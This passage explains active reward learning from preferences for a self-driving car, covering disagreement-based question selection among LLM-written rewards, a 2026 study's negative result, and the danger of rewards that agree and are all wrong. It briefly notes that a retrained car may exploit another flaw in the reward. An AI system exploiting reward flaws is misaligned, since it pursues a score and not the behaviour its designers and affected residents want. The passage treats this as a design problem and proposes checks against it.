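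Choosing questions by disagreement doesn't always help. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the methods did better with questions chosen this way than with random ones when tested on real judgements from many people, and none predicted those judgements well. The main method was designed for one person's preferences, so the result is weaker evidence about a single passenger. With a crowd, the pairs that the rewards rank differently may also be the pairs that people rank differently, which would make each answer less informative.

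A more serious problem is that the rewards can all agree and still be wrong. If every LLM-written reward measures closeness in seconds, all of them could give the accelerating car a high score, and the designer would never ask residents about it. She can make a shared omission less likely by using different models and prompts and including a reward written by a person. She can also show residents the behaviour that scores highest, even if all the rewards agree on it. For the ten ways of dealing with a cyclist, one such question would reveal the fault. After correcting the reward and training the car again, she would have to ask about the new top-scoring behaviour, since it may exploit another flaw in the reward.
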